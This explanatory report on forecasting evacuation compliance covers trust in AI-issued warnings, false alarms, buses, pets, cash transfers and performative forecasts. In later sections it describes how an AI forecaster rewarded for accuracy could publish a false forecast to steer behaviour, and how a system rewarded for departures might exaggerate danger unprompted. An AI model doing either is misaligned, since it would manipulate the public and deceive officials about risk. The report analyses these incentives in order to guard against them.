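Suppose a forecaster expects 70% of households to leave under a county's evacuation order. If an AI system issues the same order, distrust of software may lower that share, or too much trust in it may raise it. Earlier false alarms may also affect the response, whoever sent them. The available experiments mostly measure what people believe or intend, and none involves a real evacuation, so the adjustment to the 70% forecast has to be a range.

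### Government warnings and AI warnings

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When the two sources agreed, trust and the intention to take protective action rose further. When they conflicted, people tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

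If people behave this way in an emergency, conflicting sources will make them more likely to act. If a county orders an evacuation while an AI app still shows a low risk, few people would stay because of the app. But if the app shows a high risk and the county says there is no need to leave, the forecaster should expect a larger shadow evacuation. However, participants in an online experiment can choose the more cautious warning without having to act on it, and the government's advantage may be smaller where people trust officials less.

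Agreement between sources may also help less than planners hope. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*, surveyed 619 people in China and found that warnings from AI, from experts and from both all increased disaster preparedness, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. They attribute this to information fatigue, though a simpler possibility is that the second warning told people little they didn't already know. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't add the two effects together.

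British adults express much more doubt about AI when asked about weather forecasts. In a survey of over 6,000 people, about 80% said they would be confident making decisions based on conventional forecasts and about 40% said the same of AI forecasts, according to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. However, few respondents had knowingly used AI forecasts. The lead author, Edward Pope, describes their scepticism as rational in the absence of direct evidence, in the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*.

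The University of Texas study mentioned earlier appears to contradict all this, because its AI-written messages often seemed more credible than human ones. In February 2025, the researchers ran emergency preparedness advertisements on Facebook, some written by AI and some by people, and tracked clicks, comments and likes. Texas Connect reports that the AI-written advertisements caused more concern, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, pointed out that people who feel safe may see no need to prepare.

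But the Austin study compared pieces of writing, whereas the Chinese experiments compared named sources. People can respond well to what an AI system writes and still distrust it as a sender, so a forecaster needs to know whether the order will carry the county's name, the AI system's name, or both.

### What an AI label changes

Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested how people react when they learn that AI helped make an official message. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. One group saw no mention of AI, one saw a statement that the CDC had not used it, one saw a label saying that AI had edited the posts, and one saw a label saying that AI had generated them. The fifth group saw unlabelled posts and then read that, according to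 news reports, the CDC had used AI and decided not to disclose it. The posts were all real and, as far as the researchers knew, made by people, so any differences between groups could be explained by what each was told about AI.

An AI label shown with a post lowered the post's credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale but did not change how often people clicked for more information. Trust in the CDC was 0.50 points lower when AI use was disclosed later than when it was disclosed with the post.

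Long and colleagues also write that people who saw a label knew 17% less of the content, which overstates the effect. The 17% is a drop in the *odds* of answering a question correctly. Participants answered about 79% of questions correctly overall, and reducing the odds by 17% from there gives about 76%.

Other experiments suggest that labels affect people's opinion of a message more than their response to it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, with or without a label attributing it to ChatGPT. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but support for the policy did not change significantly. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), AI-written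 policy messages shifted the views of 1,601 Americans by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labels did not weaken the effect.

*Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* is the closest of these experiments to an emergency instruction. People's intention to follow the aftercare advice averaged 6.52 when a real person gave it on video, 6.53 when a realistic AI avatar did, and 6.27 when a cartoon-like avatar did. Disclosing that AI had made the video had no significant overall effect on that intention, but it made people less willing to return to the dentist. These results support a small adjustment for evacuation orders but don't prove that a small one is enough, because dental aftercare is much less disruptive than leaving home at night.

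Researchers disagree about whether the wording of the label matters. Long and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels "edited" and "generated". Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted". Cheng, in *Building trust in AI during crises*, reports that clear disclosure raised trust among people surveyed in the United States and Britain, especially when the message highlighted human oversight.

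Late disclosure does more consistent damage. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports an experiment with 997 people in which an AI byline shown at the start had no significant effect on credibility, but revealing concealed AI use afterwards reduced it. A forecaster can't assume that people will never find out about AI use, whatever officials decide about disclosure. One news story could change how residents respond to the county's next order, even if the wording and the software stay the same.

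### Following a machine that is wrong

People sometimes trust machines too much in an emergency. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide participants in an ordinary task, then simulated an emergency with a fire alarm and artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. Because the sample was so small, a refusal rate of about one in eight would still be consistent with this result.

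The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans* gives several possible reasons why participants followed a robot in an emergency experiment. They may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought the experiment required it. They were also university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The researchers could deter people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

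Later experiments also found excessive trust. In a University of California, Merced study of simulated life-or-death decisions, about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds when it disagreed with them, according to Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI*. UC Merced's *Study* adds that the researchers had warned participants that the advice, which was in fact random, could be wrong. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024) likewise concludes that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't, but Wagner also worked on the 2016 robot study, so this is not independent confirmation.

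These studies suggest that people express distrust of AI when asked their opinion of it, but trust a machine too much when it tells them what to do and they have to act at once. The time people have to decide and what they stand to lose by complying probably explain much of the difference. Someone in a smoky corridor has seconds to decide and little to lose by walking the way the robot points, while a household under an evacuation order has more time and more to lose. Wang and colleagues note that recent visible errors and tasks that call for subjective judgement also tend to increase distrust of algorithms.

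Over-trust is most likely with earthquake alerts, instructions to go indoors, and directions to people already driving. Distrust is most likely when an AI system openly orders a burdensome evacuation many hours ahead, particularly after a mistake that made the news. Both can occur in the same evacuation, since a family might doubt the order for two hours and then follow an AI-generated route past a road-closure sign. These are inferences from studies of very different tasks, and researchers could test them by giving people the same AI instruction with different deadlines and burdens.

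The source effect probably also varies between groups. Bian and colleagues found that the influence of AI warnings differed substantially with education. Junfeng Jiao, a researcher on the Austin project, described age as one of the biggest influences on trust in AI. A single adjustment for a whole county could therefore underestimate compliance among students and overestimate it among older people.

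### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that are false alarms, meaning that the event does not happen. It is about 75% for American tornado warnings. Many forecasters fear a "cry wolf" effect, in which each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next warning.

Laboratory evidence gives some reason to worry about false alarms. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful electric shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each false alarm reduced the credibility of the warning system, according to Nautilus. PreventionWeb reports that a later University of Washington experiment found that false alarms contributed to noncompliance with weather warnings. But the effect may be weak, because lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance, according to a review of the same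 research.

Two large surveys of tornado warnings reached opposite conclusions about false alarms. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. Residents of counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, and the odds fell by about 2% for each extra percentage point in the ratio. At that rate, if 70% of people act in a county where 60% of warnings are false, about 61% would act in a similar county where 80% are false.

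People's impression of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did, and it bore little relation to the actual false alarm ratio. Residents may learn from false alarms without being able to say how many there were, or the counties may differ in some other way that affects how people respond. Trainor and colleagues urge caution and call for more research.

*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported acting. Its estimates are precise enough to make an effect as large as Trainor's unlikely in that region, and they lean slightly in the opposite direction. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of tornado warnings were false, while the actual average for their counties was about 87%.

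Lim and colleagues also asked how people would respond after a false alarm. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. False alarms may delay people without reducing the number who eventually act. A study that measured only whether people had taken shelter would miss such a delay.

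Casualty data, by contrast, suggest a cry-wolf effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, after allowing for factors such as tornado strength. However, the study didn't observe how people responded to warnings, so weaker response is only one possible explanation.

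*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond. In an online experiment described by Nautilus, people spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Those given forecasts with many false alarms spent less than people given more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not they had received a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of safety. A history of false alarms could therefore lead more people to stay during an evacuation, and a history of missed warnings could lead to more shadow evacuees.

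The evidence doesn't support lowering predicted compliance by a fixed amount for each false alarm. For tornado warnings, a reasonable range is from no effect to a drop in compliance of about nine percentage points when the false alarm ratio is 20 points higher. The range should be wider for evacuation orders, because an unnecessary trip to a motel is a much greater burden than ten minutes in a basement.

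### Mistaken alerts in Hawaii, Los Angeles and Carnation

Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 ended with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Many residents noticed that they heard no air raid sirens, according to Nautilus, and those who went online were usually reassured sooner. In a follow-up study, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more willing to take precautions next time. A forecaster who looked only at average trust could miss these opposite reactions.

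On 9 January 2025, while fires were already burning in Los Angeles, Los Angeles County mistakenly sent an evacuation warning to phones across the whole county, which has nearly ten million residents. The warning was meant only for people near the Kenneth Fire. The county sent a correction about 20 minutes later, but some phones received more mistaken alerts the next day. A day and a half before the first false warning, the evacuation order for West Altadena had come too late. Residents had therefore seen officials issue both a late order and a false warning in the same week. If they reacted like the participants in the online experiment, some would have become slower to obey orders and others quicker to leave without one, so a forecaster should have widened the estimates for both behaviors.

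Carnation, Washington, lies downstream of a dam with a warning siren. In July 2020 a crew accidentally set off the siren and a recorded message saying the dam had failed. Cars soon filled the road out of town. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. The mayor, Jim Ribail, told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". This is one official's account, but it describes what people did rather than what they said they would do. The dam has never failed, so residents had no accurate alarm to weigh against the false ones, whereas a tornado follows about a quarter of tornado warnings.

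A few mistakes could put an AI system that rarely orders evacuations in the same position as the Carnation siren. They could also damage trust over a much larger area, because people in one county may hear about an error the same software made in another. It is not yet known whether people forgive an AI system's false alarms less readily than an official's.

A forecaster should count false alarms as recipients would. Trainor and colleagues found that people define the term in many different ways, and some included siren tests. Google counts very few of its earthquake alerts as false, but about 15% of users who answered its survey had felt no shaking, and some of them may have considered the alert false. Openness about what went wrong can limit scepticism after a false alarm, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023). People tired of alerts can switch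 some of them off. If they later miss a real order, the forecaster should count that as non-receipt, not as distrust of that order.

### Turning the source effect into a range

The forecaster should first consider who recipients will think is giving the order. If a county signs an order that AI drafted, the forecast based on human orders needs little adjustment at first, though the range should allow for people finding out that AI drafted it. If the AI system sends the order in its own name, the forecaster should apply the full range from the start.

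Forecasters can set that range by multiplying the odds of leaving by a lower and an upper figure. A forecast of 70% means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. A multiplier of 0.5 reduces the forecast to 54%, and a multiplier of 1.25 raises it to 74%. The multipliers are judgements, since nobody has measured them for an evacuation. The lower one is more pessimistic than the experiments on labels suggest, because those messages required so little of people. It is less pessimistic than the Met Office survey, where the gap between 80% and 40% would imply a multiplier of about 0.17 and a forecast of 28%. The upper one allows for some over-trust without assuming that families will follow an AI system's instructions to evacuate as readily as students followed a robot down a corridor.

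The forecast based on human orders already had its own range. With the 12-point error used earlier, the two sources of uncertainty combine as follows.

| What the range includes | Households leaving, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast error only | 580 to 820 |
| Source effect only | 540 to 740 |
| Both | 410 to 850 |

The range in the last row is somewhat too wide because it combines both errors at their worst values. But even a narrower range would leave planners unsure whether most households will go.

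Planners should then test the evacuation plan at both ends of the range. At the low end, they should test whether responders could still help everyone who stayed or left late. After a recent false alarm, they should repeat that test with slower departures, because people may spend longer checking whether the warning is real. At the high end, they should test whether the roads could carry all the traffic, including shadow evacuees. They should also consider the possibility that the instruction is wrong, such as a route towards the fire, because high compliance would then put more people in danger.

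After each AI-issued order, the forecaster should compare the outcome with the forecast and adjust the source effect, but only part of the way. A poor response might reflect distrust of the AI system, or just the ordinary error that affects any forecast. If both ranges are equally reliable, the share of the gap to close is

source uncertainty² ÷ (source uncertainty² + ordinary error²)

Here the source range of 54% to 74% is 64% plus or minus 10 points, and the ordinary error is 12 points. The share of a miss to carry into the next forecast is 10² ÷ (10² + 12²), or about 41%. If only 54% of households leave, the central forecast for the next similar order should therefore fall from 64% to about 60%. If the order proves to be a false alarm, or a news report reveals that the county had concealed its use of AI, the forecaster should widen the range again before making the next forecast.

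## Changing the plan to fit the forecast

When a forecast shows that many people will stay, officials can reword the order to try to persuade more people to leave, or change the plan so that more people are able to. Rewording can't provide transport to people who need it, and where the roads are already nearly full, a more persuasive order can worsen congestion. Officials may still be tempted to start with rewording because it is quick, especially with an AI system that can draft fifty versions in a minute.

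Suppose officials order 40,000 people out of a zone and tell 60,000 people next door to stay. They forecast that 65% of the zone (26,000 people) and 20% of the neighbours (12,000) will leave. At 2.5 people per car, that makes 15,200 cars. The roads out carry 2,400 cars an hour, so they need 6.3 hours to get out. The danger arrives in seven hours.

The plan seems to work, but only because 14,000 people stay in the path of the danger. If everyone in the zone drove out, there would be 20,800 cars and clearance would take 8.7 hours. After seven hours, about 10,000 people from the zone and neighboring areas would still be waiting to get out. A message that persuaded everyone would have moved many people from their homes into a traffic jam. Planners should therefore calculate the clearance time under full compliance before trying to raise compliance, and change the plan first if that time is too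 long.

### Timing, stages and routes

The simplest change is to give the order earlier. In the example, an order issued two hours sooner would leave nine hours, enough for everyone. It might also raise compliance, since Jiang and colleagues found lower compliance and longer delays where orders came late or at night. Better hazard forecasts make early orders easier to justify. Matias and Brandt report that Google's models can predict urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. But the earlier officials act, the less certain the hazard is, and the more often they evacuate people unnecessarily.

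Officials can also ask for a different action. *Review of NUREG-0654, Supplement 3* (Jones, Bixler and colleagues, 2007), a study for the American nuclear regulator, modelled several responses to a reactor accident. For a large, fast and short release of radiation, evacuation was better only if people could complete it within about four hours. Otherwise, sheltering indoors until the radioactive plume had passed and then leaving was safer.

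Planners can have people leave in stages. Jones and colleagues modelled a hypothetical site with an evenly spread population and found that staged evacuation beat a standard one in every case, though sometimes only slightly. In *Optimal Evacuation Control in Large Urban Networks With Stochastic Demand* (2025), Hammerl, Jin and colleagues simulated a flood on Amager, a low-lying island in Copenhagen. Their program measures the traffic, predicts how many more drivers will want to leave, and calculates the best schedule for releasing them. It applies only the first step of that schedule before measuring again. Across 10,000 scenarios, this reduced queueing by an average of 27% compared with letting everyone leave when they chose.

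To minimise total delay, the program lets people nearest the exits go first, because they clear the road soonest. But on a coast, the people furthest from the exits may be closest to the water, so a planner may prefer to send them first, as the later Galveston plan did. The method also relies on officials being able to hold cars back with phone instructions, loudspeakers or police checkpoints. A family that can see the water rising may not wait its turn, so planners also need to forecast whether people will comply with an instruction to wait.

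More road capacity helps everyone who drives. Officials can add it by reversing inbound lanes (contraflow). If that raised the capacity in the example from 2,400 to 3,000 cars an hour, everyone in the zone could leave in 6.9 hours instead of 8.7.

### Buses

People without cars need another way to evacuate. In *Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters*, Del Prete, Valente and colleagues (2025) reviewed 98 studies from high-income countries. They listed barriers to evacuation, including lack of money, limited mobility, and having neither a private vehicle nor adequate public transport.

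Louisiana offers the best-known test of evacuation by bus. After Hurricane Katrina stranded thousands of people in New Orleans in 2005, the state developed a plan to evacuate people by public transport, which it first used for Hurricane Gustav in 2008. City buses collected people from 17 pickup points, according to Pacific Standard's *Mass Evacuation Worked in Rehearsal, But …*. Claims Journal (2008) reports that an estimated two million people left coastal Louisiana and that very few stayed behind compared with Katrina. The buses weren't the only reason, since the memory of Katrina had probably made people more willing to leave.

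In *City-Assisted Evacuation Plan Participant Survey Report*, Kiefer, Jenkins and Laska (2009) surveyed 364 people who had used the New Orleans scheme. Almost half had no vehicle, and another quarter said they couldn't afford to leave on their own or that their car was unreliable. Nearly three-quarters were satisfied with the scheme, though most of those who commented on the shelters were unhappy with them, often because they felt unwelcome. Some evacuees had thought they would have to pay for transport, food and lodging, which a clearer message could have corrected. The researchers didn't interview people who stayed, so the survey can't show how many evacuees would have stayed without the buses.

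It is also hard to know how many seats to provide. More than 18,000 people had registered for the scheme, but Kiefer and colleagues report that 59% of registrants who evacuated left some other way, usually with family or friends. Other figures in their report put the share nearer half. Many other residents who might have needed a bus had never heard of the scheme, according to a research summary from the Federal Transit Administration. Registers of people who need help are usually incomplete, partly because some people don't want to disclose a disability. Jones and colleagues report that Linn County, Iowa, almost doubled its register by working with local service groups.

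Buses also need drivers, and the state sent none with the ones it supplied to Terrebonne Parish, southwest of New Orleans, before Gustav. Officials there had about 125 buses to move 2,500 people. According to the Houma Times, the evacuation, which officials expected to take three to four hours, took nearly a day, and about 500 people spent the night on the floor of the civic centre. When Galveston used buses before Hurricane Rita, each carried only about half its rated capacity because people brought so many belongings, according to Jones and colleagues. They also found that many hospitals and nursing homes had planned to use the same bus and ambulance companies. Each plan might have worked alone, but there weren't enough vehicles when everyone had to leave at once.

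### Pets and door-to-door visits

Some people with a car and somewhere to go still won't leave an animal behind. *Challenges of Managing Animals in Disasters in the U.S.* attributes 20 to 30% of failures to evacuate to pet ownership, based on several studies of real evacuations. However, *Pet Ownership and Evacuation Prior to Hurricane Irene* found that owning a pet did not significantly predict staying. About half the owners who stayed (20 people) said concerns about their pets had greatly influenced them, but more (26) mentioned wanting to watch their property. A shelter that accepts pets will therefore help some of these households evacuate, but others will still stay.

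Accommodating pets is still fairly cheap. Officials can hand out cardboard carriers and leashes door to door, and open a shelter where owners can stay with or near their animals. In New Orleans, an animal charity supplied carriers to bus passengers, and none of those surveyed expressed concern about how their pets were treated.

Door-to-door visits also reach people whose phones are off. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research on non-nuclear evacuations, which found that the most effective way to warn people was to send emergency workers through the streets, using loudspeakers or knocking on doors. But the zone in the example has 16,000 households if each has 2.5 people, and 200 teams spending five minutes at each household would take about 6.7 hours to visit them all. The last households would have only about 20 minutes to get out before the danger arrived. Officials would have to send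 teams first to streets with network outages or many older residents, and use loudspeakers elsewhere.

### Cash before a flood

Evacuating costs money, and people who can't afford it may wait until they have no choice. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, tried paying people before the 2024 floods in Kogi, a state in central Nigeria (GiveDirectly, *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria*, 2025). Staff chose six districts and registered eligible residents in advance. A payment became due once forecasts, based on Google's AI flood model and checked against residents' observations, showed a fifth of a community's area flooding.

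GiveDirectly sent $105 each to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, before the floods peaked on 21 October. It paused to check identities and paid another 1,400 people three days after the peak. The summary at the top of its account wrongly describes all 4,600 as paid before the peak. Recipients said they used the money to move children and older relatives to higher ground, build bamboo rafts for their food and belongings, and buy supplies.

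The charity reported these results itself, without a comparison group, and doesn't say how many of the people who left would otherwise have stayed. It also reports large gains in income and savings, but these followed a second payment of $210, so they are weak evidence of what the early money did. Remote registration missed people without phones, who tend to be the poorest.

The International Rescue Committee ran a stronger test in northeast Nigeria in 2022. It randomly divided 1,450 households into two equal groups and gave each household about $450, one group before the flood and the other after it. Both groups received early warnings. It found that households paid before the flood did more to prepare and relied less on harmful ways of coping. This is good evidence that the timing of the money matters, though the published summary gives no separate result for evacuation.

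Early payments can go to the wrong places. In Mozambique in 2023, GiveDirectly paid $225 each to 4,183 people ahead of a predicted flood that never reached their villages, while some nearby villages it had not registered did flood. An unneeded payment still helps a poor family, so it does much less harm than an unnecessary evacuation.

### The example with a changed plan

To use these measures, planners have to know why people would stay. Suppose that, of the 14,000 people expected to remain in the zone, 4,000 would never receive the order, 5,000 couldn't leave without help, and 5,000 would choose to stay. Officials send teams and loudspeakers to those who wouldn't receive the order, provide 100 buses for those who need help, and give people just outside the zone a clear message that halves the shadow evacuation.

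| | Original plan | Everyone in the zone drives | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the zone by car | 26,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Leave the zone by bus | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Leave from next door | 12,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Cars on the road | 15,200 | 20,800 | 14,400 |
| Clearance time | 6.3 hours | 8.7 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Remain in the zone | 14,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The changed plan moves 35,000 people out of the zone, 9,000 more than the original, and takes slightly less time. It doesn't depend on persuading anyone who chose to stay. If all 5,000 of them changed their minds and drove out, clearance would take 6.8 hours, still just inside the limit. Officials can now encourage people to leave without dangerously overloading the roads.

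The calculation assumes the road is full from the first minute, but people take time to check the order and pack. With the departure curve used earlier (s = 2 hours), clearance would take about 20 minutes longer. The calculation also leaves out the buses, which would add around five minutes if each took up as much road as two cars, and crashes or thick smoke, which could add far more.

Some of the plan's assumptions are optimistic. It assumes that everyone the teams reach will leave by car, though some would need a bus and others would refuse. If the people they reach responded like the rest of the zone, about 34,400 people would get out. The plan also assumes that each of the 100 buses carries 50 passengers. If the buses were half full, as in Galveston, officials would need 200 buses or a second trip. The weakest assumption is that a message to neighbours would halve shadow evacuation, because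 nobody has measured the effect of such a message. If it had no effect, clearance would take 7.0 hours and the last cars would leave as the danger arrived.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A *performative forecast* changes the behaviour it predicts once people or planners act on it. If officials send buses because of a forecast, some of the people predicted to stay will leave, so the forecast will look wrong afterwards even though the response succeeded. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) compares this to doctors predicting an illness so that they can prevent it.

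In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasts were impossible because publishing a forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast could still come true, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the argument with a graph of the outcome against the published forecast, both running from 0 to 1, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

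Suppose people are readier to leave if they expect others to, so that

share who leave = 0.4 + 0.4 × published forecast

In an invented example, 76% of people leave if officials publish a forecast that 90% will, and 60% leave if the forecast is 50%. If the share who leave is always 0.4 plus 0.4 times the forecast, only a forecast of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 67%, comes true. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in an evacuation.

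A forecaster who didn't know the formula could approach the answer by publishing each result as the next forecast, going from 90% to 76%, 70% and then 68%. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data settles in a similar way if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model and certain other conditions hold. A town won't have enough evacuations to do this, so a forecaster would have to use surveys or data from other places to estimate how people respond to the forecast.

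The curve can also have a break. Suppose 45% of a district will leave without buses and 65% with them, and officials send buses only if the forecast is below 50%. Any forecast below 50% then leads to 65% leaving, and any other forecast leads to 45% leaving, so no single forecast comes true. Jordan (1980) found a different limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. Even in a well-behaved economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

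In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can get around such breaks by choosing between forecasts at random. In the district, they could forecast just under 50% a quarter of the time and exactly 50% otherwise. Averaged over many forecasts, half the residents would leave, as forecast, but the buses would come only one time in four. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass every calibration test and still be poor. It would be far better to give officials two forecasts, 45% leaving without buses and 65% with them, and let them send the buses.

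### Choosing which forecast to publish

Rewarding an AI forecaster for accuracy can give it a reason to influence people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning* (predicting people's behaviour better) from *steering* (pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict). *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that standard ways of rewarding honest forecasts can encourage steering when the forecast affects the outcome.

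A common scoring method gives each household a 1 if it leaves and a 0 if it stays, then uses the squared gap between that number and the forecast as the penalty. The accurate forecast of 67% gets an average penalty of 0.22. Under the earlier formula, a forecast of 100% would make 80% of households leave and get a penalty of only 0.20, so the system would score better by publishing a false forecast. In this example, officials could remove the incentive by comparing the forecast with the share of all households that left, since only a forecast of 67% would then receive no penalty.

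That doesn't help when several forecasts would each come true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI system forecasts the chance of a bank run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published. An evacuation could work the same way if people mostly copy what they expect their neighbours to do. A forecast that 30% will leave might keep most people at home, while a forecast of 90% might lead most of them to leave.

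Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, and whoever chooses one influences how many people leave. Officials may have a good reason to publish the higher number if the roads can carry the traffic. But a person should make that choice and record why, because otherwise an AI system that seems only to predict the evacuation will determine its size. Officials could also tell the public that the result depends on what people expect, or publish the order and its reasons without a forecast.

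### How officials could misuse a compliance forecast

The most obvious misuse of a forecast is to withdraw help from places where many people are expected to stay. An official short of buses might take "35% will stay" to mean "35% will refuse to leave" and send the buses elsewhere. In the example, that would abandon 9,000 people who would have left with a warning or a lift, along with the 5,000 who had chosen to stay.

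If a district gets no buses because a model predicted low compliance, compliance there will be low and the forecast will seem to have been right. A model trained on the result will predict low compliance there next time. Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bank predicts that a borrower may default, charges a higher interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely. Conversely, if buses raise compliance and nobody records that they came, the model may wrongly predict that the district will comply without them. A dataset should therefore store the buses, visits and payments in each area, along with the time of the order. Jiang and colleagues intended their map of badly damaged areas with low evacuation rates to identify communities that need more support, which is the right way to use such a forecast.

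Officials can also treat people who stay as having accepted the consequences. Before Gustav, Mayor Ray Nagin warned that anyone who remained in New Orleans would get no emergency services, according to Claims Journal. Some residents arguably knew the risk and took it. But people who never heard the order didn't accept the risk, and neither did people who waited for a bus that didn't come or children whose parents decided to stay. Even adults who chose to stay may have misjudged the danger, and their choice doesn't mean that rescuers who could safely reach them should leave them to die.

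Someone who stays may call for help when the wind or fire is at its worst, and a crew that responds risks its own lives and can't help anyone else in the meantime. Commanders have a duty to those crews, so they can justify stopping rescues while conditions are too dangerous. They should base that decision on the conditions and apply it equally to a man who ignored three warnings and a woman who had no way to leave. Once it is safe to go back in, crews should start with whoever they can save.

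If officials forecast that 5,000 people will remain, they can place boats and crews nearby, open a strong building inside the zone as a last refuge, and tell residents when rescues will probably stop. "Crews may not be able to reach you after 6 p.m. because of the wind" gives people a fact they can use to decide whether to leave. The message should include it only if commanders expect to stop rescues at about that time.

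## Deciding whether to overstate the danger

However good the plan is, some people who could leave will choose to stay, like the 5,000 in the last example. Officials could try to persuade them to leave by describing the danger as worse than forecasters think it is. An AI system might do this without being asked if its developers reward it for the number of people who leave.

### The case for exaggerating

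People often underreact to danger. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a study of Galveston residents after Hurricane Ike, reports that in most regions 30 to 40% of residents in official evacuation zones fail to leave. Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, fewer than half the people in mandatory zones left, according to *Improving Coastal Storm Evacuation Messages* (Cuite, Shwom and colleagues, 2017). Wrongly staying is also a much worse mistake than leaving needlessly, because a family may drown rather than lose a few days and the price of a motel. Stronger wording takes almost no extra effort, and if it persuades one more person in a hundred to leave a zone of 40,000, it gets 400 more people out.

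Exaggeration might even make people's beliefs more accurate. Suppose forecasters put the chance of deadly flooding at 40%, and residents habitually halve any figure officials give them. Residents would then believe the correct figure only if officials told them 80%, since hearing 40% would lead them to believe 20%.

Officials may also be too timid about issuing warnings. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. An official who decides to overstate the danger may only be cancelling out this reluctance.

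Doubling the stated risk because people halve what officials tell them works only if everyone discounts by the same amount. Suppose the true risk is 40% and officials announce 80%. If half the town takes them literally, those people will believe 80%, and some will put a frail parent through a journey that makes sense at 80% but not at 40%. Residents who learn that officials double their figures will also discount more steeply. If they start dividing by three, officials would have to announce an impossible 120% to convey a 40% risk.

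A frightening message also does harm if it fills the roads with people from the next zone. The case for overstating the danger assumes that frightening people makes many more of them leave, an assumption researchers have tested.

### "Certain death" before Hurricane Ike

As Hurricane Ike approached Texas in September 2008, the local National Weather Service office warned that people who stayed in one- or two-storey homes despite evacuation orders "will face certain death", according to Scientific American's *Meteorologists to Texans*. The Los Angeles Times' *Citing faith and fate, some plan to ride out Ike* quotes a softer version, "may face certain death". It reports that more than a million people left southeast Texas, while roughly 90,000 in three counties stayed.

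Forecasters had warned that the storm surge, the rise in sea level a storm causes, could reach 25 feet. Skoloff (2008) reported for the Associated Press that the actual surge was about half that. About 60% of Galveston's residents had left, and only a handful of people on the island died, according to Fort Worth Weekly's *Galveston's Seawall Became Its Maginot Line*. The words "certain death" overstated the forecast, because forecasters had said only that a 25-foot surge was possible. The lower surge doesn't prove that they were wrong to fear 25 feet.

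Rebecca Morss and Mary Hayden interviewed 49 residents afterwards for *Storm surge and "certain death"* (2010). About 20% said the statement helped persuade them to leave, and one man said it made him stay to prove it wrong, according to *We only talked to survivors* (2011), an account from UCAR, the American research consortium where Morss and Hayden worked. UCAR reports elsewhere that others called the statement "overblown" or "ridiculous" and suggested they might take similar warnings less seriously in future.

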